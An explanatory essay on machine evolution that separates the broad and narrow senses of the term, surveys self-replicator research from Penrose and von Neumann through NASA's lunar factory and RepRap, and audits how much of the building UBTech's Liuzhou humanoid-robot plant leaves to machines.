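# Machine evolution and how to judge whether it has arrived

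## What machine evolution is and how it differs from automation

Machine evolution is a scenario in which machines design, build and choose their successors, generation after generation, without needing people for any part of the work. A generation is one full round in which existing machines produce new ones that can produce the next. Successive generations form a lineage. People may have designed and built the first machines in the lineage, and they may continue to watch it, own it or live off its output, as long as later generations would still appear without them.

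The idea of machine evolution goes back to the 1860s, when readers of Charles Darwin applied his theory to the machinery of the Industrial Revolution. Novelists, mathematicians and engineers have worked on it since, sometimes meaning different things by it.

### A broad sense and a narrow one

Some writers use the term much more loosely. In Humanist Perspectives' *Machine Evolution*, Justin Bullock, Christopher DiCarlo and Elliot McKernon of the research group Convergence Analysis define it as "the process by which machines change over successive generations". In this broad sense, machines have evolved for as long as people have made them. They find a counterpart in engineering for each of the main mechanisms of biological evolution. A new laptop inherits its screen and speakers from older laptops. A factory that makes phones from one template is reproducing them. The move from wired to wireless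 headphones was a mutation, and so was Clippy, the office assistant that Microsoft added to its programs and later removed. A television with an internet connection is a recombination of two older machines. Selection occurred when buyers preferred touchscreens to keypads and touchscreen phones took over.

People carry out or direct every step in these examples. In the narrow sense, the scenario described at the start, machines do the designing, building and choosing. A claim that machine evolution has begun is trivially true in the broad sense but would be momentous in the narrow one, so it matters which sense a speaker means. Better phones are evidence only for the broad claim.

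The Humanist Perspectives essay moves from one sense to the other. It names the growing role of machines in designing and making new machines as one of three trends, and concludes from this trend that technoselection, a stage at which machines partly direct their own evolution, is probably near. It also grants that technoselection "has not yet taken over". The essay is useful for its definition and its list of ways in which machines differ from organisms. However, it offers little to someone who wants to know how far along the trend is, because it presents the trend as self-evident and does not measure it.

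### Three kinds of self-replicator

A lineage needs machines that can produce machines. Most research on this concerns self-replicators, which are machines, or groups of machines working together, that can produce a working copy of themselves. Taylor and Dorin, who research artificial life (the field that builds lifelike systems in software, hardware and chemistry), sort this work into three kinds in their history of the idea, *Rise of the Self-Replicators* (2020).

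A standard self-replicator only makes faithful copies of itself. Lionel Penrose, a British geneticist, made one out of wood in 1957. He cut blocks in two shapes, A and B, which could hook together either as A-B or as B-A. He laid them in a channel too low for one block to pass another. When he shook the channel, the loose blocks knocked together but never linked. If he first put in one hooked A-B pair, the blocks that collided with it tilted into the right position and hooked together as more A-B pairs. A B-A pair produced only B-A pairs. Because every new pair matched the original, this design could never produce anything new.

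An evolvable self-replicator passes variations on to its offspring, and some variants then do better than others. Nils Aall Barricelli, a Norwegian-Italian researcher, ran the first such system on a computer at Princeton in 1953. His world was a strip of squares, each empty or holding a small whole number. In an earlier version, worked out by hand on graph paper, the rules copied a number *n* into the square *n* places away, and where two numbers landed on the same square they put a different number there. This gave him reproduction and heritable mutation, the bare requirements of Darwin's theory, but it disappointed him because the numbers never became anything more complex. That result suggests that copying and mutation alone don't guarantee open-ended improvement. He then changed the rules so that a number could reproduce only with the support of another number nearby. Clusters formed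 that reproduced as wholes, and over thousands of generations one dominant type of cluster followed another. When he set successful clusters against each other, he concluded that evolution had improved their ability to survive.

The third kind is the manufacturing self-replicator, which makes useful goods as well as copies of itself. The American mathematician Edward Moore proposed one in *Scientific American* in 1956, which he called an artificial living plant. It would run on sunlight, take raw materials from air, water and soil, copy itself, and yield materials that people could harvest. Moore thought it might be developed in five to ten years for $50–70 million if all went well. He did not want the plant to evolve, "lest it take on undesirable characteristics". A year later the German computer pioneer Konrad Zuse described a workshop with the range of machine tools needed to copy every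 tool in it, and asked what the simplest workshop would be that could grow into a whole industrial plant. In 2020 Taylor and Dorin wrote that most hardware of this kind was still at the stage of concepts and prototypes.

Machine evolution requires machines that can both evolve and manufacture other machines. If Moore's plants worked exactly as he wished, they would cover a coastline with identical machines, leaving no variation for selection to act on. Barricelli's clusters did change, but inside a computer that other people had built and kept running. John von Neumann, the mathematician who worked out the general theory of self-reproducing machines in the late 1940s, planned for both abilities from the start. His abstract machine could build other machines and pass on changes.

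Even that combination does not specify where the changes come from. In von Neumann's scheme, they are accidents in the stored instructions. Taylor and Dorin distinguish a more radical possibility, in which a parent machine works out an improved design and uses it to build its offspring. They note that current debates about the risks of AI now consider this possibility too, and no longer only accidental changes.

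### Four cases, and what people still do in each

As Taylor and Dorin point out, other machines probably made every component in almost any modern device. Machines also mined and processed the raw materials and carried the finished goods to the shop. The fact that machines make machines is therefore not evidence of machine evolution. Benjamin Disraeli, the future prime minister, already marvelled at it in an 1844 novel about industrial Manchester. Machine evolution differs from ordinary automation in the human share, the part that people still have to supply in each generation. Four cases show how much this share can vary.

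A lathe that cuts parts for other lathes does only one of the tasks needed to produce the next generation. People do nearly all the others, and without them the lathe could produce only parts. They draw the part, choose the steel, set up the cut, and fit the finished part to castings, bearings and a motor that the lathe could not have made. They also decide whether the firm keeps producing that model.

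In a factory that runs day and night with nobody on the floor, the human share of on-site labour is zero, but people are still responsible for the plant's design, goals and renewal. They designed the product and the plant, ordered the machinery from other firms, and will replace it when it wears out. They also choose what the factory makes, which in most cases will be something other than factories.

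Even a factory in which robots build robots can fall short of machine evolution if it still depends on people. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which gave English the word "robot", robots do most of the production in a factory and people hold only the senior posts. The robots rise up and win, but they cannot make any more of themselves because the only document with the formula for the living material no longer exists. People worked only a tiny share of the factory's hours, so measuring their percentage of the labour would not have shown that the factory could not do without them.

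An AI system that writes code for its successor, the model meant to replace it, is almost the opposite of the workerless factory. The machine does design work, while people still do much of the rest. They ordinarily decide what the successor should be able to do, provide the chips, electricity and data, judge whether the result is good enough, and put it into service. The share of the code that the system writes, whether a tenth or all of it, measures its contribution to the design of one generation. We can't infer from it who obtains the chips or who would reject a bad successor.

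In a full machine lineage, machines would obtain the materials and energy, work out the design, build it, test the results and decide which version to build again, and the machines they built could do the same. People might still do some of the work, as long as none of it was necessary. One way to test this is to ask whether the lineage would continue without people for more than one generation, since stocks of spare parts can hide a dependence for a long time. Machines can maintain themselves or outlast people without producing a new generation, as two old stories show. In E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909), a global machine looks after every human need and has a "mending apparatus" for its own faults, until the mending apparatus itself breaks down. In Joseph Kelleam's *Rust* (1939), robots outlive the human race and try to design and build others like themselves before corrosion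 destroys them, but fail.

### From Butler's letter to the first working models

In the earliest versions of the idea, machines reproduced but did not evolve. In 1802 the clergyman William Paley imagined a watch containing the tools to make an exact copy of itself. He argued that however long the series of copies ran, the first watch still needed a designer. In July 1860 the American botanist Asa Gray, reviewing Darwin in *The Atlantic*, compared natural selection to the way people improve boats by altering old ones, keeping the best sorts for each use and abandoning the others. He added that if boats could breed, they would pass down their variations as cattle do. Gray was describing machine evolution in the broad sense. For it to count in the narrow sense, the boats would have to breed.

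On 13 June 1863, Samuel Butler, a young Englishman running a sheep farm in New Zealand, published a letter called "Darwin Among the Machines" under a pseudonym in the Christchurch newspaper *The Press*. He wrote that machines were developing far faster than animals or plants ever had, and that people were creating their own successors. For a time these successors would depend on people to feed them, repair them and produce their offspring, and would probably treat people well for that reason. He then raised the possibility of machines with their own reproductive organs. He advised destroying all machines immediately, but suspected it was already too late.

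By the time of his novel *Erewhon* (1872), Butler had dropped the assumption that a machine must reproduce on its own. Bees pollinate plants, and only some of the ants in a colony breed, so a society of different machines could count as reproducing if its members together produced the next set. He also argued that the market drives improvements in how machines produce machines, because people put labour and thought into them when they believe it is profitable. In this account, people still design and breed the machines. As a robot says in a 1933 story by Laurence Manning, "Machines evolving with humans doing all work!" Scholars disagree on whether Butler meant to support Darwin or make fun of him. Either way, he observed fast progress in machines that needed people for everything. Fast progress is still the most common evidence people offer for machine evolution, but it doesn't prove it by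 itself, just as it didn't in 1863.

Alfred Marshall, later a founder of neoclassical economics, left people out of the process. In a talk to a Cambridge discussion club around 1867, he described a robot with a brain of wheels and bands. The bands tightened whenever two wheels turned together, so the robot learned by association. He said such a machine might make others like itself with slight accidental differences, and those best suited to their surroundings would find fuel most easily and run longest. The talk went unpublished until 1994, so it had little influence. George Eliot brought the idea to far more readers in 1879 with a chapter on machines that supply, repair and reproduce themselves without consciousness.

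The idea of machines that design their own offspring appeared in magazine fiction. Taylor and Dorin (2018), in *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*, find it in S. Fowler Wright's *Automata* (1929), where machines no longer need people to service them and eventually replace them. In John W. Campbell's *The Last Evolution* (1932), people and machines live in peace until invaders arrive from another solar system. The machines respond by designing a more intelligent machine, which leads to further rounds of design. In Philip K. Dick's *Second Variety* (1953), an army leaves its killer robots to manufacture themselves because nobody can safely go near them, and new, more human-looking types begin to appear. Taylor and Dorin searched mainly in English, so there may be earlier examples in other languages.

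Over about a decade from the late 1940s, von Neumann, Barricelli, Penrose, Moore and Zuse turned parts of this (copying, mutation and manufacture) into theory, working models and engineering proposals. Design by the machines themselves appeared only in fiction for much longer. As late as 2020, Taylor and Dorin knew of no serious scientific investigation of it.

### Whether directed change counts as evolution

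The objection that machines do not really evolve is an old one. In 1910 the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald argued in *Scientific American* that machines and organisms both transform energy and both evolve towards greater efficiency. An American Theosophist newsletter, *Century Path*, objected that the comparison fails because human technology changes only through conscious human selection. The objection has force, because mutations arise without regard to their usefulness, most of those that have an effect are harmful, and natural selection has no plan. Engineers, by contrast, do not alter an aircraft at random to see which changes work.

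Bullock, DiCarlo and McKernon accept most of this in the Humanist Perspectives essay. They say that technological change is directed from outside. Engineers can compare many solutions before anyone builds one, and they can revive an idea that has been out of use for generations, whereas a gene that disappears from a population is gone unless mutation recreates it. Machines also have no sex, and so no sexual selection. They call their analogies tentative and imperfect, but they reply with Darwin's notion of artificial selection. Breeders turned wolves into Chihuahuas by choosing which dogs to mate, and farmers turned a wild grass called teosinte into maize over roughly 10,000 years. Both changes are accepted as evolution even though people's deliberate choices shaped them.

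The reply is right about the word "evolution", since heritable change under selection is evolution whether or not somebody is choosing. But it covers only half of the engineer's work. A dog breeder chooses among puppies whose differences arose by chance, while an engineer also creates the differences on purpose. The objection therefore still applies to anyone who borrows biology's conclusions as well as its vocabulary. The slowness of biological evolution is no reason to expect machine lineages to evolve slowly. The fact that natural selection favours organisms that strive to survive also does not by itself establish that machines built to a deliberate design will do the same.

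The 1910 complaint applies differently to the narrow sense of machine evolution. It was about conscious *human* selection, and in this scenario people are no longer necessary. If machines came to do the conscious choosing, the newsletter's description of technology would no longer be true. Taylor and Dorin add that the builders of self-reproducing machines need not keep to the mechanisms of biology. They could aim mutations at a particular goal, or have a parent machine copy everything it has learned directly into its offspring. The artificial life researchers Doyne Farmer and Alletta Belin had already considered, in 1991, artificial organisms that deliberately rewrite their own genetic material. Such a lineage would be directed at every step, but it would still have inheritance, variation and selection.

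Another objection is that machines could never do the designing. The American author Wilford Hall wrote in 1891 that no inventor expects a machine to produce inventions more complex than itself. Hall was wrong in principle, since von Neumann showed how a machine can build offspring more complex than itself, but whether any actual machine does so is a question of fact.

### Six questions for any claim

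Selecting, designing and building are separate activities. A breeder can select without designing as an engineer does, a workerless factory can build without designing, and a code-writing AI can design without building. A claim that machine evolution has arrived has to hold for each of the three separately.

1. What is supplied from outside? Penrose's blocks needed a carpenter to cut them and a hand to shake the channel. Moore's plant was to need only air, water, soil and sunlight.
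2. Who builds? The answer has to cover the machines that do the building, and whether the new machines can build in their turn.
3. Who designs? Writing out the details of a plan that somebody else has settled is a smaller thing than settling it.
4. What is inherited? A change made in one generation has to reach the next, or every round starts again from the same place.
5. Who selects? With phones it was the buyers. In a laboratory it may be whoever decides which model to train further and which to drop.
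6. How fast do the generations follow one another? Moore's commercial minimum was that his plants should double in number sooner than money doubles at compound interest.

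## Deciding what counts as the machine and what it is given

In 1980 the Japanese machine-tool maker Fujitsu FANUC announced a plant near Lake Yamanaka where industrial robots would make other industrial robots. Freitas and Zachary (1981), who had just worked on self-replicating factories for NASA, reported that it would need only 100 supervisory staff. Yet Gershenson and Čejková (2021) wrote in *Artificial Life* that factories in which robots construct robots "have never existed in the real world". Both accounts are defensible. A plant like FANUC's counts as robots constructing robots if they may be given all the motors, chips and steel they need, but not if they have to start from ore. We have to decide what counts as part of the machine before we can ask what it gets from outside.

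### Four places to draw the boundary

A single robot arm in such a plant cannot reproduce. It may tighten the joints of another arm, but it does not make them, and it depends on the conveyors, jigs and other robots around it. The plant as a whole builds complete robots, but it does not build other plants, and it would stop if its suppliers no longer delivered bearings and circuit boards.

Moving the boundary out to the supply chain makes those suppliers part of the machine. Henry Ford came close to owning a whole chain at River Rouge, the complex he began outside Detroit in 1918. His ships brought iron ore, timber and limestone from his own mines, mills and quarries, his plantations in Brazil sent rubber, and the works made its own iron, steel, glass, tyres and engines. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, the standard survey of physical self-replicators, credit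 the complex with making and assembling nearly 100% of the parts of its cars. But River Rouge produced cars, and to count as a self-replicator it would also have had to produce its own blast furnaces, presses and the hundred miles of railway inside the works.

A whole industrial economy does pass that test. Freitas and Merkle quote the engineer George Friedman, who called the set of all factories in the United States an existence proof, because as a system they can clearly produce more factories, "or where else did they come from?" Critics object that this economy contains people and would die out if they stopped having children. Freitas and Merkle reply that a system which produces all of its own structure is self-replicating whether people or machines control it. That is a reasonable use of the word, but the factories in Friedman's example still need people, which is what matters for machine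 evolution. Freitas and Merkle also reply that medicine may one day end ageing, so that the workforce would never need replacing, but such an economy would still need a workforce.

A wide boundary makes replication easy to find, but it counts millions of people as part of the machine, and excluding them leaves a device that can't reproduce.

However, no single machine has to do everything. Richard Laing, who led the NASA work on replicating systems, had earlier described an automaton in two parts, each able to examine and rebuild the other. The pair reproduces even though neither part copies itself. In *RepRap*, Jones, Haufe and colleagues (2011) draw the same distinction for hardware. In unit reproduction, one device makes all of its own parts. In unit growth, a group of machines jointly makes every machine in the group, as a sufficiently well-equipped machine shop could. Showing that no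 robot in a factory can copy itself therefore doesn't refute the claim that the factory can reproduce.

### Listing what crosses the boundary

The first step in the check is to name the unit and keep to it, because it is easy to treat the self-sufficiency of an economy and the absence of workers in one workshop as properties of the same machine. The next is to follow the unit through one generation and list everything that comes in: raw materials, finished parts, energy, information, repair and control. The last is to mark every item that people supply, either by hand or through an industry they run, which includes electricity from the grid but not sunlight or soil.

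Konrad Zuse, who had proposed the self-copying workshop, arrived at a similar list in 1967. As Taylor and Dorin recount, he used the word *Rahmen* (frame) for everything that a self-replicator's surroundings must provide, and judged its autonomy by how elaborate a frame it needed. He thought the practical course was to leave control outside the machine, but admitted that one might then doubt whether it still replicated itself. Zuse started building an assembly machine along these lines but abandoned it in 1974.

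The list of what a machine is given will never be empty. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the report of NASA's 1980 summer study, quotes the mathematician John Kemeny's remark that no machine can reproduce out of nothing, but neither can a human being. The condition in which things are supplied matters more. John von Neumann saw that choosing sufficiently complicated parts would eliminate the whole problem of self-reproduction. The NASA team's example was a robot that only has to insert a fuse into another, otherwise complete robot. At the other extreme, an account that had to place every atom would be unmanageable, and even DNA doesn't contain instructions that detailed.

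The team also planned a series of demonstrations that can serve as a scale for how much help a machine gets. In Phase A, a robot arm builds a copy of itself from ready-made parts and subassemblies, copies its program into the new arm and switches it on. The copy must then build another copy, a step the team called the Fertility Test. In Phase B, the system also makes useful products. In Phase C the arm receives only bars, sheets and ingots, and in Phase D only soil and ore. The team expected Phase C to be much harder than A or B because the system must also make the machines that make the parts.

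### What closure measures

Closure is the share of its own needs that a self-replicating system supplies. Freitas and Merkle distinguish closure in matter, energy and information. A computer virus has complete information closure, since it carries every instruction for making another virus, but it supplies none of the computers or electricity it needs. A closure figure therefore means little unless the reader knows which needs it covers.

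The ability to make a part isn't sufficient either. In *Feasibility*, the engineering section of the NASA report, the team asked whether the system can make every kind of part, make enough of each, and make them fast enough.

They also gave a condition for the list of parts to end. Each machine added to make a missing part has parts of its own, so the list converges if each part requires fewer than one new part on average and grows forever if it requires more than one. With *r* new parts per part, an initial list of *N* grows to *N* + *Nr* + *Nr*² and so on, which adds up to *N*/(1 − *r*) when *r* is below one. At *r* = 0.5 the list doubles, and at *r* = 0.9 it becomes ten times as long.

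Two NASA engineers, von Tiesenhausen and Darbro, argued in *Self-replicating systems* (1980) that the list of machines needed to make other machines must eventually stop growing. All existing machines contain a finite number of parts, and one machine can make several kinds of part, so a finite set of machines can make them all. This is right, but a finite set could fit in a shed or be as large as the industry of a continent. The NASA report conceded that nobody knew the smallest size of a self-sufficient machine economy.

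### The Cornell cubes

In 2005 Hod Lipson's laboratory at Cornell University produced what is probably the best-known physical self-replicator. *Self-reproducing machines* (Zykov, Mytilinaios, Adams and Lipson, 2005), published in *Nature*, described robots built from identical motorised cubes. A diagonal cut divides each cube into halves that swivel against each other, so a stack of cubes can bend like an arm. Electromagnets on the faces let the cubes grip and release each other. Live Science's *New Robots Clone Themselves* (2005) described a stack of four cubes that built another stack of four in two and a half minutes, with the unfinished copy helping to build itself.

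People placed fresh cubes at the feeding stations, and contacts in the table supplied the power. If the stack counts as the machine, each four-cube robot required four finished cubes from outside it. The stack did all the assembly but made none of the parts, so its closure by parts was zero.

The Cornell machine assembled copies of itself from motors, magnets and electronics that were made earlier and elsewhere. The usual error in this subject is to call this self-replication without mentioning the supplied parts, because the copying is the part one can watch. Jones and colleagues avoid the confusion by using separate terms, self-assembly for putting parts together and self-manufacturing for making them. Freitas and Merkle remark that small devices which assemble themselves from a few simpler parts have proven "remarkably easy to build", and Penrose's wooden blocks did this before the Cornell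 machine. The Cornell group did not hide the dependence on supplied parts. Lipson told The Engineer that self-replication is a continuum and not a yes-or-no property, and the researchers called their machines simple compared with living things. They established that a machine can do the assembly without human guidance.

Later work has tried to start from simpler parts. Taylor and Dorin report that Will Langford and colleagues proposed in 2017 to build machines from just thirteen types of part, covering structure, flexible joints, electronics and motion. Taylor and Dorin judged in 2020 that self-assembling robots as a whole still copied themselves too slowly, and needed surroundings too specialised, for any significant evolution in practice.

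### RepRap, the printer that prints some of itself

Adrian Bowyer of Bath University created RepRap, a 3D printer that lays down melted plastic in layers. It makes many of its own parts, and people put them together. Bowyer modelled the arrangement on pollination, Butler's example. People would be the bees, and the useful things the printer made for them between copies would be the nectar.

The first copy was working in Bath by May 2008. Its parent had printed all its plastic parts except a belt tensioner, which the new machine printed for itself in about twenty minutes. People bought the motors, electronics, steel rods and screws, assembled the machine, and adjusted it with callipers. A computer prepared the printing instructions. Jones and colleagues accurately call this assisted self-replication.

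How much of itself does a RepRap make? The answer depends heavily on the way of counting.

| What one counts | Share the printer makes |
|---|---|
| Parts by number, without nuts, bolts and washers | 48% |
| The same, after swapping rolling bearings for plain ones | 57% |
| All parts by number | 13% |
| Mass, version I (14 kg) | about 10% |
| Mass, version II (7 kg) | about 19% |
| Cost of materials, version II (€350) | about 8% |

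The shares by number come from Jones and colleagues. The other shares are calculated from their figures for weight, printed volume and cost, assuming the plastic weighs 1.2 grams per millilitre and costs €20 a kilogram.

Counting parts by number treats a washer and a motor as equal. Jones and colleagues note that gluing the machine together instead of bolting it would have removed most of the fasteners and raised the printed share from 13% towards 48% without giving the printer any new ability. The share by mass can rise because the rest of the machine gets lighter. It nearly doubled from version I to version II for this reason, while the share by number stayed at 48%. Value comes closer to showing where the difficult work lies, since motors and electronics are expensive for their weight, but it changes with prices and depends on whether one prices the raw plastic or the finished part.

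In his thesis on the printer's mechanical design, *Towards a Self-Manufacturing Rapid Prototyping Machine*, Sells (2009) expected the 48% to rise to 67% soon, and to 94% once the machine could also print resin, flexible plastic and a conducting alloy. He did not expect it to print the motors, cable, heating element and some of the electronics until the far future. The RepRap project later gave a figure of 70% and planned to print circuitry, though not chips.

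RepRap still spread quickly. Four machines existed at the start of 2008, and Jones and colleagues estimated that there were about 4,500 two and a half years later, a little over ten doublings. It is unclear how much of this growth came from self-copying, because the total includes printers of related designs that make few or none of their own parts, and the team could not tell how many were copies made by other RepRaps. Their firmest evidence for the total was the sale of at least 3,000 electronics kits, which the machines could not make.

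By 2016 owners had mostly stopped using their printers to make other printers, if Hackaday's *Getting it right by getting it wrong* (2016) is correct. The article, written by a supporter of the project, says that an "infinitesimal percentage" of owners print other printers, because a factory-made machine costs far less than the parts for a home-made one. It cites no survey, but the economic explanation is plausible. Factories can make nearly all of a device's successors even if the device is able to help copy itself.

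### NASA's lunar factory

NASA's interest came from the cost of launching things. In 1979 a workshop for the agency considered how to make a million tonnes of solar cells on the Moon, starting from 100 tonnes of equipment. According to Freitas and Merkle, the group estimated that this would take 6,000 years with a plant that only made cells, and under 20 with one that also made more plants. The following summer Robert Frosch, the head of NASA, pressed a study group at Santa Clara to take full self-replication seriously, and four of its members formed a separate team to do so.

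One of their two designs was a factory that grows from a 100-tonne seed. Some robots level the ground and use focused sunlight to melt lunar soil into paving. Others dig soil and carry it to a chemical section, which extracts the elements. A fabrication section turns these into parts, and an assembly section turns the parts into machines, including more of the factory. The whole factory counts as the machine, and the team meant it to take in little besides soil and sunlight.

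The report's figure of 90–96% closure is easy to misread because the team took it from earlier studies of space manufacturing plants that did not replicate. The team called the missing 4–10% "vitamin parts", meaning light items that are hard to make, such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments.

Their own estimate was about chemical elements. For each element they worked out how much soil the factory must process to obtain enough of it for one kilogram of product:

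soil needed per kilogram = share of the element in the product ÷ (share in the soil × fraction recovered)

They assumed the plant would recover 93% of each element. Lunar soil is 6.8% aluminium, so a product that is half aluminium needs about 8 kilograms of soil per kilogram. Copper makes up only 14 parts per million of the soil, so a product with just 0.1% copper would need about 75 kilograms. The trace ingredient therefore determines how much soil has to be mined.

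The team ran this for three lists of ingredients. In each case, processing 2 to 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product gave more than 90% closure. Reaching 100% took 45 kilograms for their own design, which used 18 elements, and 2,984 kilograms for a mix of 84 elements modelled on American industry. They concluded that it may be cheaper to stop at 90–95% and ship the rest from Earth.

None of this shows that the factory could make parts such as ball bearings, even from soil with enough iron. An appendix, *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector* (LMF is the Lunar Manufacturing Facility), estimates that the seed would contain about a million parts and says that a rigorous proof of parts closure was "beyond the scope of the present study". Such a proof would have taken tens of thousands of hours of work. The team argued instead that parts closure was plausible because the seed would consist of the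 bolts, shafts, springs and tubes found in most machines, which casting, extrusion, vapour deposition and laser cutting could probably produce. This argument is reasonable for most of the factory but weak for the parts it is least likely to be able to make.

Frosch left NASA with the change of administration in 1981, and the new leadership did not fund the plan. In 2013 Philip Metzger and colleagues proposed starting with equipment that cannot fully replicate, running it from Earth, and gradually making it more self-sufficient. Alex Ellery, who has worked on printing electric motors from lunar materials, argues in *Are self replicating machines feasible* that a self-replicator needs close to 100% closure of matter, energy and information, including every tool that makes its parts. The NASA team's advice to import the last few per cent suits an owner who wants cheap lunar industry, but Ellery's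 standard is the relevant one for a lineage that has to continue without people.

### Why the last few per cent can stop growth

Suppose a 100-tonne system with 96% closure by mass doubles ten times. It grows to 100 × 2¹⁰ = 102,400 tonnes. Of the 102,300 tonnes added, 4%, or about 4,090 tonnes, came from outside. Friedman pointed out that 96% closure still cuts the material to be shipped by a factor of 25.

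However, the imports have to double too. The first doubling needs 4 tonnes from outside and the tenth needs 2,048. If the suppliers can send only 100 tonnes in the time of one doubling, the system can complete five doublings and reach 3,200 tonnes, but the sixth would need 128 tonnes of imports. From then on, the system can add at most 2,500 tonnes in each period, however fast its own machines work, so its growth becomes linear instead of exponential.

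Measuring closure by mass also treats the missing parts as interchangeable, which they aren't. If each new 100-tonne factory needs 40 one-kilogram electronic controllers from outside and makes everything else, its closure by mass is 99.96%. With a stock of 400 controllers, one factory can build ten more, but the next would have no controllers and would not run. A lack of bearings would have the same effect, since motors can't run without them. Growth is limited by whichever necessary part runs out first, and a percentage by mass doesn't show that limit.

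The obvious remedy is to count chip-making as part of the machine, but this adds a lot of mass. Friedman noted that it takes many tonnes of equipment to produce a few ounces of chips, which is why microelectronics came first on everyone's list of vitamin parts. The NASA team allowed 7 tonnes of their 100-tonne seed for chip-making, based on a personal communication. The equipment has its own lenses, pumps and controllers, which the machine would also have to make. Freitas and Merkle expect the problem to shrink for machines that build with individual atoms. They calculate that a molecular arm designed by the nanotechnologist Eric Drexler, which no one had built, would weigh only about 50 times as much as one of its parts, whereas chip-making equipment weighs roughly 35,000 times as much as its chips.

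## Checking how much of the building machines do

How much of the building machines do is a separate check from closure, which is the share of its own needs that a system supplies. A factory can buy every part from outside and still leave the work on those parts to machines, or it can make everything on site by hand. An obvious test case is the plant in Liuzhou, in southern China, where the Shenzhen company UBTech started producing humanoid robots on 12 September 2026. UBTech described the method there as "robots building robots", which is true of some of the work. To find out how much, we have to split production into stages and ask whether people or machines do each one.

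### The stages of building a robot

Building a humanoid robot begins long before the assembly line. *Humanoid robots fuel growth of related industries* (People's Daily Online, 2026) reports that each robot has 40 to 50 or more motors, and a technician at a Chinese steel company estimates that 10,000 robots need about 100 tonnes of electrical steel for them. The company's researchers ran over 600 formulation tests to develop a suitable 0.2-millimetre sheet. In a Shanghai garment workshop, Lei Wen sews the padded covers that protect robots when they fall.

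An audit therefore needs to cover at least seven stages: mining and materials, components, assembly, testing, transport, repair, and building the next factory. Three questions apply to each stage. Who or what does the work on an ordinary day? If the people involved left, how soon would production stop? Did the lineage produce the machines that do the work?

Averaging the answers would be a mistake because production needs every stage. If machines did everything except the wiring, the plant could finish no robots without people to wire them. Productivity figures can hide this. If machines take over a fraction *f* of the labour hours and the rest stay the same, output per worker rises by a factor of 1/(1 − *f*), which is ten when *f* is 0.9 and a hundred when it is 0.99. Either increase would transform the economics of the industry, but people would still be needed to build every robot.

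### Who does what at Liuzhou

Nearly everything published about the plant goes back to UBTech, so a dozen outlets that agree are not a dozen independent sources. *China's UBTECH Opens World's First 10,000-Unit Humanoid Robot Factory* (Kanchwala, 2026) traces the claims to a company post on WeChat. The fullest account, *每10分钟下线1台 机器人造机器人！优必选超级智慧工厂年规划产能超万台* (张 and 刘, 2026), is an article for a Shenzhen news site, with photographs supplied by UBTech.

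The company says the plant covers 14,000 square metres and mainly makes two families of robot, the two-legged Walker S and the Cruzr. Cruzr robots already work there, unstacking boxes, loading pallets, carrying materials and feeding them to the line. They use 3D vision to handle boxes that have shifted. Global Times' *‘Robots building robots’* adds that driverless vehicles and forklifts link the assembly, testing and storage areas, and that software developed with Siemens schedules the work and tracks quality.

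The claim is much weaker for final assembly. 张 and 刘 list collaborative robots (arms designed to work safely next to people), power-assist manipulators (lifting devices that take the weight of a part), driverless carts and rotating benches. They explain that this equipment relieves workers of lifting heavy parts by hand, which implies that people still work on the line. The Turkish newspaper Sözcü states outright in *İnsansı robotlar kendi fabrikalarını kurdu* that humanoids do not assemble other humanoids from start to finish, and that human workers still share the precision assembly with specialised automation and robot arms. A Vietnamese article, *UBTECH mở nhà máy, cứ 10 phút ra một robot hình người*, describes the arms as helping workers to tighten screws. These accounts are more careful than the slogan, but none appears to rest on a visit to the plant.

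Driving screws is probably the most automated part of the assembly. Each robot has more than 2,000 screws in over 50 sizes, and 张 and 刘 describe a system that feeds them, sets the torque, drives them in and records the result. At one robot every ten minutes, the line would have to drive more than three screws a second. 张 and 刘 describe no comparable machine for the wiring.

| Stage | UBTech's own humanoid and wheeled robots | Other machines | People |
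|---|---|---|---|
| Mining and materials | No reported part | Suppliers' equipment | Run the supplying industries |
| Components | No reported part | Suppliers' equipment | Run the suppliers' factories |
| Assembly | Bring the parts | Collaborative arms, lifting aids, screw-tightening system | Share the precision work |
| Testing | Undergo the tests | Over four hours of testing, then a lighting tunnel for appearance | Role unclear |
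| Transport | Unstack, palletise, load, carry | Driverless vehicles and forklifts | Work beside the robots |
| Repair | No reported part | None reported | Role unclear |
| Next factory | No reported part | Simulation software | Plan it at UBTech and Siemens |

At Liuzhou, the arms and the tightening system come closest to building a robot, but they are not among the plant's main products. To equip a second plant by themselves, Cruzr robots would have to make this equipment too.

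There are good reasons to give the precise work to fixed machines and people. In January 2026, UBTech said its Walker S2 was at most half as efficient as a human worker, according to *UBTech*, by the German research institute MERICS. Huanqiu reported that in a July 2024 trial, a Walker S Lite spent 21 days moving materials in a car factory and reached only about 20% of human efficiency. UBTech had little to gain from the 2026 admission, so the admission deserves more trust than the slogan.

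Another Chinese factory, in Foshan, divides the work in a similar way. It belongs to the robot maker Leju and a partner, and can also produce 10,000 humanoids a year. People's Daily Online reports that driverless carts deliver the parts, technicians assemble the robots alongside automated equipment, and someone gives each finished robot a firm push to test its balance. The industry blog Xpert.Digital claims that state media advertised a "human-free" plant where workers actually wire sensitive electronics by hand. A blog is weak evidence for what state media said, but People's Daily Online itself mentions the technicians.

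UBTech presented its Walker S3 robot on 29 November. According to the Russian article *Представлен UBTech Walker S3* (2026), the company claims that the robot has half as many screws as its predecessor and 66% fewer cable connections, and that it is 40% less complex to assemble. If so, people will have less to do for each robot even if the machines on the line gain no new skill. The human share of assembly can therefore fall because human engineers simplified the product.

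### What one robot every ten minutes means

The ten-minute figure is a design rate. Xinhua's *Humanoid robot mass-production plant put into operation in Liuzhou, China* (2026) says the plant "can" work at that rate, while *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026), from the car-industry news service Gasgoo, describes the line as already doing so.

The two headline numbers are at least consistent with each other. Building 10,000 robots at ten minutes each takes 100,000 minutes, or about 1,670 hours. That is 208 eight-hour shifts, which fit into a normal working year with some slack. Running nonstop for a year, the same line would produce 52,560 robots, so the planned capacity is about 19% of the maximum. That looks more like the schedule of a plant with a day shift than of one that can run without people, but it is only a hint, because UBTech might also have allowed for breakdowns or weak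 demand.

Ten minutes is the interval between one finished robot and the next, not the time it takes to build one. Each robot spends over four hours in testing, so at least 24 must be in testing at any moment to keep that pace. Working out how quickly one robot could make another requires the total time from raw material to working machine, plus the time to equip a new line.

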